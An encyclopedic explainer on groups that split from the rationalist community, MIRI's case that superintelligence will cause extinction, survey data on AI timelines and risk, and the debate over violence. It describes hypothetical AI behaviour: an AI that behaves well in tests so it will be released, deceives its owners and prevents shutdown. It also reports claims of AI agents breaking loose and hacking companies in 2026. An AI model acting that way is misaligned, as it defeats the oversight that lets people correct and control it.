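# Splinter groups from the rationalist community and their views on imminent AI catastrophe

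## What is the rationalist community, and which groups have split from it?

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who want to think more clearly, most of whom regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to human survival. It grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s, especially LessWrong, and its social centre is the San Francisco Bay Area. Several small groups have since broken with it, drifted away or formed their own circles inside it. Some seem to have hurt nobody, but others left former members with lasting distress, and police have linked people from one group, the Zizians, to several killings.

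### How the community formed

In 2000 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It originally aimed to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to make it do so, and the institute turned to that problem. Progress was slow, and by 2020 its leaders doubted that the field would succeed in time. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the problem. The protest group Stop AI takes roughly the same position, while the accelerationists want something close to MIRI's original goal.

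The community grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. In 2006 he, the economist Robin Hanson and others started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to hold truer beliefs despite the mind's habitual errors. In 2009, according to LessWrong's own history, Yudkowsky moved to a new site of that name and seeded it with his daily essays, the Sequences. They covered cognitive biases, decision-making and probability, which Yudkowsky treated as a measure of how sure a person is. On that view, it makes sense to put the chance of nuclear war this century at 10%, even though nobody can repeat the century to see how often war happens. Rationalists would later estimate the chance of the end of the world in the same way. Yudkowsky also wrote a long Harry Potter fan novel with a rationalist hero, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users said it had led them to the site.

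The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a spin-off of MIRI, opened in 2012 and had held about 60 workshops on reasoning by early 2020. From 2016 it concentrated on people working to reduce the risk from AI. Many rationalists shared group houses because Bay Area rents are very high, and by 2017 four of these houses stood close together on one street in Berkeley, in a local community of a few hundred people. A rationalist's employer, landlord, friends and partner could easily all belong to that community.

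The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good for a given amount of money or effort. Many people belong to only one of the two, but they are closely linked in Berkeley. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written around 2022, describes most of the senior effective altruists there as working on AI safety. Nobody runs the rationalist community as a whole. Yudkowsky is its best-known writer but has kept his distance from organising it, according to Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with the community's more troubled offshoots for that investigation.

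### The vocabulary of AI risk

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good, and the two can differ. LaSota, the central figure of the Zizians, thinks that killing animals is murder. For anyone with that view, an AI that faithfully served makers who eat meat would be aligned in the first sense but a catastrophe in the second.

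Rationalists who fear superintelligence think it could be catastrophic even if it doesn't hate people. In the community's stock example, a company puts a superintelligence in charge of its paperclip factories and tells it to make as many clips as possible. The instruction sets no upper limit and doesn't list the things the company would never sacrifice for clips. The AI works out that more metal and electricity mean more clips. It also works out that its owners will switch it off if they realize what it plans to do, and that it can't make clips once it is off. So it behaves well until nobody can stop it, and then follows its instruction exactly by taking the metal, the power and eventually the land that people live on. A weak AI with the same badly written goal would do much less damage, such as overspending on wire.

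A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will match or surpass human ability in all areas. People often give the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of this happening. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The figure is less exact than it looks because one person who says 20% may be counting only extinction, while another also counts a future in which humans survive but have no say in anything.

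The timing of superintelligence and the risk that it kills everyone are separate questions. Someone can think superintelligence is fifty years off and will then almost certainly kill everyone, or expect it in three years and look forward to it. Rationalists disagree about both questions, though Brennan reports that many expect human-level AI very soon and extinction to follow unless people make heroic efforts to prevent it.

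### Taking ideas seriously, and agency

Two of the community's ideals recur in accounts of the groups that went wrong. The first is "taking ideas seriously", which means changing a belief and then carrying the change through everything else one believes and does. A person who loses a religious faith has to do this on a large scale, because so many other convictions rested on it. Most people usually don't do this. Brennan's 2025 essay *Taking Ideas Seriously* gives the example of people who teach a class on the moral necessity of veganism and then walk to the campus cafeteria for a bacon cheeseburger.

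Brennan defends the ideal on the grounds that moral progress depends on it. The people who campaigned against slavery acted on an argument while nearly everyone around them followed custom, and a person who always follows custom will never do better than the society that set it. The argument against the ideal is that following custom also rarely leads a person to do much worse than their society, whereas anyone who lives by an argument needs it to be right. Brennan thinks that most people who have lived by an argument made large mistakes somewhere along the way. To protect themselves, many effective altruists hold to lines they will not cross whatever their calculations recommend. Many also distrust any conclusion that both rests on long speculation and demands everything they have. These precautions are sensible, but they are themselves ideas, and they protect only people who take them seriously.

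The other ideal is "agency". LessWrong defines it as acting effectively with one's environment to achieve one's goals, and adds that the more agency a being has, the better one can predict its actions from its goals. *The Power of Agency*, an early LessWrong essay, defines an agent as something that chooses so as to fulfil its explicit desires as far as possible, given its explicit beliefs. It argues that hardly any human meets this standard for more than a few moments. It encourages readers to imagine what a real agent could do with its health, its money and whole societies, and then try to become a bit more like one. A closing note credits conversations with Michael Vassar, whose own circle is discussed below.

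One commenter on the essay objected that getting to the top would also take a willingness to lie, steal and kill, and another replied that this was false. A third compared the essay to a cigarette advertisement, saying that for every reader it inspired to change, ten more would end up slightly worse off because they had one more standard they could not meet. By the time Brennan was writing, the word had also come to cover a readiness to do things that are unusual or against the rules. Some advocates have had second thoughts about that part. *Agency Needs Nuance* revisits its writer's earlier advice not to let social boundaries constrain you too much. It raises the concern that this advice was too crude, and that bold social moves matter less than learning the details of a problem and doing the work.

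A person who takes a strange idea seriously and has agency will act on it, while one who hates to break rules will probably just seem odd. Brennan calls the combination of seriousness and agency dangerous, but also credits it with the community's early and correct warnings about Covid-19. These ideals were common throughout the community, so they do not by themselves distinguish the groups that ended badly. Leverage Research, in its history and FAQ of January 2023, describes its early years as an attempt to gather "talented, agentic individuals" to work on projects that would change the world. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, sought similar people, and its former residents mostly remember learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing party games.

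### Which groups count as splinters

A splinter group is a group that drew most of its members from the rationalist community and then left it, became unwelcome there, or developed its own doctrine. Many of the better-known ones were also high-demand groups, meaning they demanded most of their members' time, loyalty and private lives. Newspapers tend to call such groups cults.

What one can infer from a group depends on its relationship to the rationalist community. Some groups broke away in open hostility, while others drifted off as their interests changed. Members of some informal circles remained in the community but held views that most people around them did not share. A few movements are included only because they reject the community's view of AI. "Splinter" is strictly the wrong word for these, since most of their followers were never rationalists.

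| Group | Relation to the community | Dates | Approximate size | Founder or central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizians | Hostile break | Late 2010s on; open break in 2019 | A dozen at most | Ziz LaSota |
| Stop AI | Hostile break, but with Pause AI | 2024 on | Small; no firm count | Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter |
| Leverage Research | Drifted away | 2011 on; first phase ended in 2019 | Almost 45 at its peak, about five later | Geoff Anders |
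| Post-rationalists | Drifted away | 2010s on | Loose online scene | None |
| Vassar's circle | Informal circle | 2010s on | No fixed membership | Michael Vassar |
| Black Lotus | Informal circle | 2010s | Unknown; one work crew had about a dozen | Brent Dill |
| Effective accelerationists | Rejects its view of AI | 2022 on | Loose online movement | Guillaume Verdon |
| Neoreactionaries | Rejects its view of AI | 2007 on | Loose online movement | Curtis Yarvin |

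The list is certainly incomplete. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs and leaves some of them unnamed to protect their members' privacy. Several placements on the list are also debatable because the community keeps no membership roll.

The Zizians are the hardest group to define, because the people called Zizians deny being a group. Critics coined the label from LaSota's pen name, Ziz. The events leading up to the split are fairly clear. LaSota came to the Bay Area to work on AI risk and co-founded Rationalist Fleet, a plan to house people on boats. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character*, the other founder explains that cheap housing was meant to free rationalists from corporate jobs so that more of them could work on AI safety. *The Zizians*, a web page critical of LaSota, describes how LaSota's blog began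 with tips on motivation and grew steadily more bitter, with its latest posts accusing CFAR and MIRI of misconduct. In November 2019 police arrested four people in Guy Fawkes masks on suspicion of barricading a retreat where CFAR was holding a reunion. LaSota's co-founder calls it an attempt at a "peaceful but annoying" protest.

Membership after that is a matter of judgement. New Humanist puts the number at no more than a dozen at any time. But Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of killing a landlord due to testify against several of LaSota's associates, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog. Counts of the deaths also vary, probably because some include suicides. Brennan gives six violent deaths in one essay and eight deaths in the other, and New Humanist gives at least seven.

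It is unclear whether Leverage Research, which studied psychology and social science in the hope of using the results to improve the world, was ever part of the rationalist community. Anders, its founder, calls the people around it a community "adjacent" to the rationalists and says he engaged with the rationalists mostly between 2011 and 2014. But the ties in those years were close. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2021), in *Updates from Leverage Research*, a statement on the organisation's behalf, lists a large LessWrong meetup that Leverage hosted in Brooklyn in 2012, the first two effective altruism summits, and more than a year of volunteer teaching at CFAR's workshops. According to LessWrong's *Leverage Research* page, the project had almost 45 people at its height, before it broke up in June 2019 and a handful of staff carried on under the old name. Leverage is best described as having drifted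 away from the rationalists, though the parting was less gentle than that suggests. Brennan found that its members had to defend or apologise for their work at rationalist parties, and so went to fewer of them.

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert, and drew its members from the rationalist scene. It counts as a circle inside the community because the community did not act against its leader, Brent Dill, until several people had publicly accused him of repeated consent violations. CFAR then banned him from its events, in 2018, and disbanded the panel that had advised that a ban was unnecessary. It called the ban provisional and "not a statement of judgment". In *Brent Dill*, a supporter, defenderofthebasic, rejects the accusations as a made-up story. One could also class Black Lotus among the groups the community shut out, though the harm that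 former members describe had happened by then.

Vassar's circle is barely a group. Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute until 2012, and afterwards a changing set of friends and admirers shared some of his criticisms of the institutions he had helped build. Some people described as members might not consider themselves part of the circle.

Stop AI is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that it split from a related movement rather than from the rationalist community itself. Its founders left Pause AI, a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, over a disagreement about tactics. Pause AI's alarm about superintelligence came largely from rationalist writing, but it recruits from the general public and never split from the community, so it fits none of the four descriptions.

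## What does the rationalist community say about when and how AI could end in catastrophe?

The rationalist community has no official view on AI. The closest thing is the view of MIRI, whose researchers think that the first superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building it. Many rationalists agree that the danger is real but think humanity's odds are much better. MIRI's argument is mainly about what a superintelligence would do once it existed, and it implies little about when that will be.

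### MIRI's argument for extinction

MIRI's staff have made this case many times. Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, present it as four claims about AI and a fifth about what governments can do. The first is that AI will not stop improving once it reaches human level. Their best precedent is the board game Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. They also point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that was good at AI research could also improve itself, then use the improvement to improve itself again.

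Go is a board game with exact rules and a clear winner, so on its own it is weak evidence about science or war. Later events have made the claim easier to believe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites the AI agents that took over hours-long programming tasks in 2025, and Anthropic's model Mythos, which by March 2026 could hack about as well as a nation state.

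MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, in a fairly thin sense of the word. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it adjusts its plan to whatever its opponent does and keeps playing to win. Bensinger and colleagues think that any AI able to finish a long job in a world full of surprises has to behave like this, because a system that drops its goal at each obstacle never finishes. As in the paperclip story, the obstacles include anyone who might switch the AI off or retrain it for a different goal. A good enough planner would look for ways to stop them, even without any instinct for survival.

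None of this would matter much if the AI's goal were a good one, but MIRI is more pessimistic about that than the community's paperclip story suggests. In that story, the company gets exactly what it asked for, but it asked for the wrong thing. Alignment researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. Bensinger and colleagues think developers are a long way from being able to make even that mistake, because nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into an AI (the problem of inner alignment). They note that engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a huge number of internal values until the system's behaviour scores well, and the system may end up pursuing something that was merely correlated with good scores. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that crave sugar and fat. Those cravings led people to good food until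 people invented junk food.

MIRI argues that testing, which would normally catch a fault like this, would miss it because a capable AI with the wrong goal would behave well in tests in order to be released. On this view, the decisive test is the first situation in which the AI really could take over, and that test can't be repeated. Much of the disagreement with MIRI is about this part of the argument, because it implies that years of good behaviour from weaker systems are almost no evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

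The fourth claim is that a superintelligence with almost any wrong goal would kill people, because it could use the matter and energy that keep them alive and because they could build a rival AI. Even if people posed no threat, the AI's self-copying factories might give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Bensinger and colleagues picture an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, or about two hundred years of thought a week. They concede that experiments would not speed up as much, but they expect the AI to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick trials.

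They also respond to the economic objection that a superintelligence might keep humans around to trade with. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything still gains from trading with a weaker one. They reply that the law holds only while the stronger party gains more from trading than from taking. For example, when people got cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned the surplus horses into glue.

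On policy, MIRI concludes that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence. It wants governments to create an "off switch", meaning that they would track specialised chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance how to shut that work down. A ban would have to last until researchers could align a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks might take several generations of researchers.

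MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. Their argument depends on four claims. Unless extinction could also happen another way, those claims must have an average probability of more than 97%, each given the ones before it, for their combined probability to reach 90%. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%.

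### What MIRI commits to on timing

MIRI is much more cautious about dates. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues said they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). According to the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first part of the book is about why AI is dangerous, the second tells a story of how a disaster might happen, and the third is about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares offer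 the story only as an example. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, summarises the book's timing as "at some point", if the companies carry on as they are.

So a reader could accept every step of the argument and expect the end in either 2027 or 2045. The date matters a great deal for how that reader ought to live, because someone with two years left can do hardly any of the things that someone with twenty can, such as retrain, have children or wait for an election or two. People who came to believe that they had almost no time got that belief from somewhere other than the argument.

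Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. Shariatmadari makes the fair point that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. The old prediction is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates, but it has less bearing on his account of what a superintelligence would do.

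### From building a friendly superintelligence to banning one

For years after MIRI took up alignment, it still hoped that a superintelligence would be built, if possible by MIRI itself. It aimed for "friendly AI", a superintelligence with goals that were good for humanity. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. If that worked, the system might end disease and poverty, and perhaps death. Superintelligence could therefore save everyone or kill everyone, depending on whether the right people solved alignment first, and anyone in the small circle working on it could reasonably wonder whether they were those people.

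By 2022 Yudkowsky had given up on that. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) dates the change to a post of 1 April that year, supposedly an April Fool's joke, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would obviously not solve alignment or even try very hard. He defined "dignity" as something people earned by raising the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, moving the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is worth as much as moving them from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. Researchers who expected to fail therefore still had a reason to do good work, and they didn't need to pretend that things were going well.

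Some readers took a while to decide whether Yudkowsky meant what he wrote, and those who thought he did had very different reactions. One wrote that seeing the post so heavily upvoted made them feel they were going crazy, and that it would make them neither happier nor more useful. Another said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment, since they could no longer leave it to the experts. A third thought Yudkowsky was right to be honest but that the post would psychologically harm some people.

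The resignation did not last, at least in public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for governments to shut down large AI projects everywhere, and a worldwide halt has since become MIRI's main demand. Groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI now also campaign for a halt. The 2026 anniversary post by Yudkowsky and colleagues has a very different mood from the 2022 post. It offers a thousand free copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asks everyone to help. But according to the post, AI agents also began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

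### How far rationalists disagree

LessWrong's own survey is the best guide to what ordinary members think, although all its respondents are volunteers (558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024). The table compares its results with those of people who work on AI safety and of AI researchers in general. The questions differ, so only large gaps are meaningful.

| Who answered | Year | Timeline | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
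| People working on AI safety (44) | 2021 | No question | Median 20% and 30%, on two questions about AI making the future drastically worse than it could have been |
| LessWrong users | 2023 | Median 2030 for AI doing experts' intellectual work (425 answers); 2040 for the singularity (397) | Median 35% for any catastrophe that kills over 90% of humanity by 2100 (493) |
| LessWrong users | 2024 | Median 2040 for the singularity (201) | Median 30% for any catastrophe that kills over 90% of humanity by 2100 (236) |
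| AI safety leaders (59) | 2026 | Median 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that can automate over 90% of jobs | Median 25% for extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 |
| AI researchers in general | 2023 | Half of the dates for full automation between about 2045 and some time after 2120 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

The LessWrong survey has no question on p(doom) itself. The nearest one covers catastrophes of every kind, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the typical member's figure for mass death from AI alone must be somewhat lower than 30%. Answers were also very spread out. In 2024 a quarter of those who replied gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave about 65% or more. The 2023 figure is shakier, because that year's question asked for the chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe and some people may have answered it backwards. (The median answer was 65%,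 which makes 35% the risk.)

The "singularity" is the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee. In 2023 the median answer put it ten years after AI could do experts' intellectual work. MIRI expects a faster sequence, in which human-level AI quickly leads to superintelligence. Both surveys came before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and members probably expect earlier dates now.

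In the 2021 survey in the first row, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, respondents who worked at MIRI gave a median risk of 80% on the first question, while those from elsewhere gave 10%. Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so the 80% is a rough number, but the gap is very large. Every respondent worked on this problem, so MIRI is an outlier even among professionals who are worried about AI.

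Those professionals are in turn more worried than most. A commenter on the 2026 survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, noted that people who expect powerful AI to be far off seldom become AI safety leaders or attend a summit on existential security. The survey therefore leans towards high risk and early dates. Even so, only 22% of the leaders gave at least a 50% chance that the AI it describes would arrive by 2030. The last row of the table comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its poll of AI researchers, whose answers were lower but still worrying, including a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

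The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three other co-authors. In the story, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the superintelligence kills nearly everyone by about 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the underlying view as one in which automated AI research causes a dangerous surge in capabilities.

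Readers who remember only the title of *AI 2027* may think its forecasters are much surer of the date than they are. The title was never quite a prediction, since Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 by publication. By November 2025 he was saying around 2030. In January 2026 he gave an 80% confidence range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, and his co-author Eli Lifland gave a range of 2028 to 2165.

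Some members think it is confused to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom). One LessWrong writer used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private and now declines to give one in public. The writer objects that "doom" covers everything from people feeling useless beside machines to extinction, and that listeners treat a high number as enough to decide what to do. Someone in 1900 might have seen a 20% chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect and still have opposed a ban on engines.

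The same writer lists six traits that would make an AI successor to humanity worth having, such as being conscious, caring about others and getting bored, and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives a 46% chance that the successor has all six traits and about a 4 in 10 million chance that it has none, as in the paperclip story. Commenters objected that multiplying works only if the traits are independent, which they probably aren't. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky thinks losing any one essential value would ruin nearly the whole future, so his argument doesn't require all six to be missing. On the writer's own numbers, the chance of losing at least one is 54%. Two people could agree on this forecast and still have very different p(doom) estimates, because they disagree about what a partly humanlike future is worth.

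Other dissenters, including former insiders close to Michael Vassar, dispute the short timelines themselves.

### Short timelines outside the community

Short timelines are no longer unique to rationalists. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. By this he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", and in November 2026 gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

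Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has asked for laws that assume something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. But he opposes a general pause, and on this the heads of the labs disagree with MIRI. They share its view of when powerful AI could arrive, but don't accept that building it would kill everyone.

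A few people from the labs come closer to MIRI's view. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that the researcher never explains what anyone should do about it. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as putting the risk at 10% within twenty years on one occasion and at more than 50% on another.

A splinter group that expects superhuman AI within a few years looks less odd now than it would have in the 2010s, when that view was well outside mainstream opinion. Many leaders of the AI industry now hold it. Near-certainty of extinction is still unusual, even among rationalists.

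### What the community says about violence

Critics ask why people with these beliefs would stop at writing books. The Dossier's opinion piece *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that if the harm is unlimited, a consistent utilitarian should find almost any response justified once petitions have failed. It accepts that leading figures have sincerely condemned violence, but says they have never explained why their beliefs don't lead to it.

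Long before anyone made the charge, Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions* that people should refuse to do certain terrible things even when they have concluded that doing them would be for the best. He reasoned that people are good at finding noble reasons for selfish or violent acts, so someone who finds a convincing argument for murder is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception.

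Critics usually quote Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, which called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the engineer John Alioto argues that this is violent rhetoric and helped to create the present mood. His host, Liron Shapira, answers that any treaty needs enforcement and that nobody gets hurt unless someone breaks it. Alioto also objects that the proposal makes no exception for countries that never signed, and this is harder to dismiss. Such a country would see an airstrike more as an act of war than as law enforcement.

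The dispute became urgent in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), Pause AI said he had no role in the group, though he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had told podcast makers before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams thinks apocalyptic talk makes people more willing to take extreme risks, and blames the heads of AI companies for much of it.

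Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, replied by distinguishing state force from individual violence. A state's laws, when they work, are predictable, so people can avoid punishment by obeying them, but they have no such way to avoid a stranger with a firebomb. He supports state force even against a nuclear power. If North Korea built a secret datacentre and diplomacy failed, he would have other states destroy it with conventional weapons. He also says he never called for "bombing datacenters", a phrase that opponents have attributed to him.

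His main argument against private violence is that it would not work, however certain someone is of the danger. A ban protects nobody unless it holds everywhere, and no single person or company is essential to AI research. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, its owners would replace him. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Violence also loses a movement the sympathy it needs to win a treaty.

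One commenter on the post thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because an attacker presumably believes that Altman is speeding AI up and that removing him would gain time. Another cited the American Revolution as violence that succeeded. A third had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. A critic of that review replied that studies that found the opposite would be hard to publish.

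The first objection has some force. MIRI itself wants delay, so it cannot treat delay as worthless, and Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on the claim that violence would make a treaty less likely. That claim is plausible and has some support from research on protests, but it is a prediction about politics, and a desperate person might predict otherwise. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who also thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, agrees that violence is ineffective. He adds that it would be immoral even if it worked, so his objection does not depend on that prediction.

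## What did Leverage Research and Black Lotus believe about saving the world?

Leverage Research wanted to save the world but decided early that AI was the wrong place to start. Its founder, Geoff Anders, thought humanity kept failing at its hardest problems because nobody understood people well enough, and he planned to fix that first. Black Lotus, the Burning Man camp, had no comparable plan. Brennan says its leader, Brent Dill, persuaded some followers that the most good they could do was to cure his depression.

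### Understanding people first

Anders told Laurenson that he planned the course of his life as a teenager, according to *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, a fact-checked history from 2026. He would settle the questions of philosophy, use the answers to understand individual minds, then work up to groups and whole societies, and only then try to change anything. He admired Lenin and Gandhi but had noticed that revolutions tended to be bloody and often failed. He also loved Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, in which a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and founds a secret society of scientists to shorten the dark age that will follow.

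This attracted money. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, gave $100,000 after a meeting where Anders showed him a spreadsheet of working weeks over a hundred hours long, and the investor Peter Thiel gave several hundred thousand more. Leverage Research estimates that its non-profit side cost $3.8 million over eight and a half years.

Leverage Research planned to save the world by using a theory of the mind to gain power. In an early version of the plan, it would use psychology to design ideas that spread easily and made people reliably benevolent. Those people would then work together to gain power and use it against disease, scarcity, bad governments and global catastrophes. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 post by a friend of several members, describes the stated aim more bluntly, as literally taking over the government of the United States or the world.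 One commenter was surprised that many members could have believed in this. Leverage calls its attitude "heroic responsibility", meaning that members tried to take on as many of the world's problems as they could and ruled none out as too hard.

### What Leverage said about AI

Between 2011 and mid-2014, Leverage considered working on artificial general intelligence and rejected it as too risky. It also rejected drugs that raise intelligence, which seemed unlikely to work soon, and improving sleep, which seemed too much trouble for the gain. But recruits in 2015 read a summary of what to take seriously in AI, and recruiters still offered "ensure artificial intelligence goes well" as one of many problems a new member might choose. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI and gave half his salary to people working on AI until he redirected the money to Anders.

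They said very little about timing. Neither Leverage's history of itself nor Laurenson's much longer account gives a date for superhuman AI or an estimate of the chance that it kills everyone. Hesketh-Rowe listed global poverty, totalitarianism and the threat of nuclear war as the problems that had troubled Leverage's first members.

MIRI was also reluctant to say when such an AI would arrive, and its *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an undated introduction to the subject, explicitly declines to forecast a date. The two organisations differed much more in what they proposed to do. In 2013 MIRI shifted its research to the mathematics of friendly AI. A year later Leverage turned down a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on training people.

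Leverage's central hope looks a lot like the loop of self-improvement in MIRI's argument, with people in place of the AI. Some of Leverage's researchers suggested in 2011 and 2012 that if they understood people better, they could improve themselves, particularly at understanding people. They did not know how powerful such a loop might become or who might misuse it, so from April 2012 they kept much of the work secret. Secrecy is a reasonable way to treat a dangerous technology, but it also made it hard for outsiders to find out whether the technology worked.

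People at Leverage Research felt a sense of emergency. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, the group believed that no other organisation had a plan that could work. A person who visited for a couple of months in 2014, commenting in *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion, remembers people working about 80 hours a week and planning to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk. This urgency did not require a belief that catastrophe was imminent. People who think the rescue of the world depends on a few dozen of them will feel guilty about wasting an afternoon even if they expect the catastrophe to be fifty years away.

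### Connection Theory, charting and belief reporting

Anders drafted Connection Theory in 2008, while he was a graduate student in philosophy. According to the theory, each person has a few basic goals and does everything to reach them. People also learn from evidence, except when the lesson would make one of those goals seem out of reach. On this view, a stubborn bad habit serves one of the person's goals, and it should disappear once the person sees another way to reach that goal.

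Anders gave the example of a man who sometimes played video games without trying to get better at them. He used a diagram of the man's goals and beliefs to predict that the man would stop once he believed he could reliably be cool. If the man kept playing after that, the theory would be wrong. This is hard to test because the main evidence of the man's beliefs would be his own account, and a defender of the theory could always say he had some further goal. Anders accepted that almost any theory can be rescued in this way, but said he had seldom needed to do it.

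He also told sceptical rationalists that he thought the theory was, strictly speaking, false, and that he cared about whether it was useful. But *Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence*, by a member of the Bay Area's effective altruism scene, complains that some of his colleagues went around parties claiming to have pretty much solved psychology. The writer had never met anyone with a conventional education in psychology who endorsed the theory. Several of the writer's cleverest friends gave it the benefit of the doubt anyway, saying they couldn't confidently put its chance of being right below 1%. People argue similarly about AI, that even a small chance of an enormous outcome deserves a lot of attention. Outsiders can at least examine a body of argument about AI, whereas Leverage's main researcher on Connection Theory conceded that the documents Leverage had released were not persuasive.

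Members applied the theory through charting. A member, often with a colleague's help, drew boxes for beliefs and goals and joined them with arrows until the cause of some unwanted behaviour seemed clear. Freeman charted his discomfort at walking past strangers. He traced it to beliefs about how society labels people as creepy and talked them through until they seemed to change. He felt relieved and was less anxious in public afterwards. Other members tried charting to improve their reflexes in a computer game, and one tried it on the cluster headaches she had had since she was seven. She told Laurenson in 2024 that the headaches had been much better since she tried charting.

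These stories may be true, and talking through a fear does help many people. But they are weak evidence for the theory, because nobody compared charting with an ordinary sympathetic conversation. Anders answered this objection by asking Tyler Alterman, a recruit who had lost faith in academic psychology, whether he would need a controlled trial to believe in a pill that made him float off the ground for five minutes each time he took it. He wouldn't, because everyone in the room could see him float. Moods and headaches, however, come and go by themselves, and only the person who has them can report a change, usually after spending hours hoping for one.

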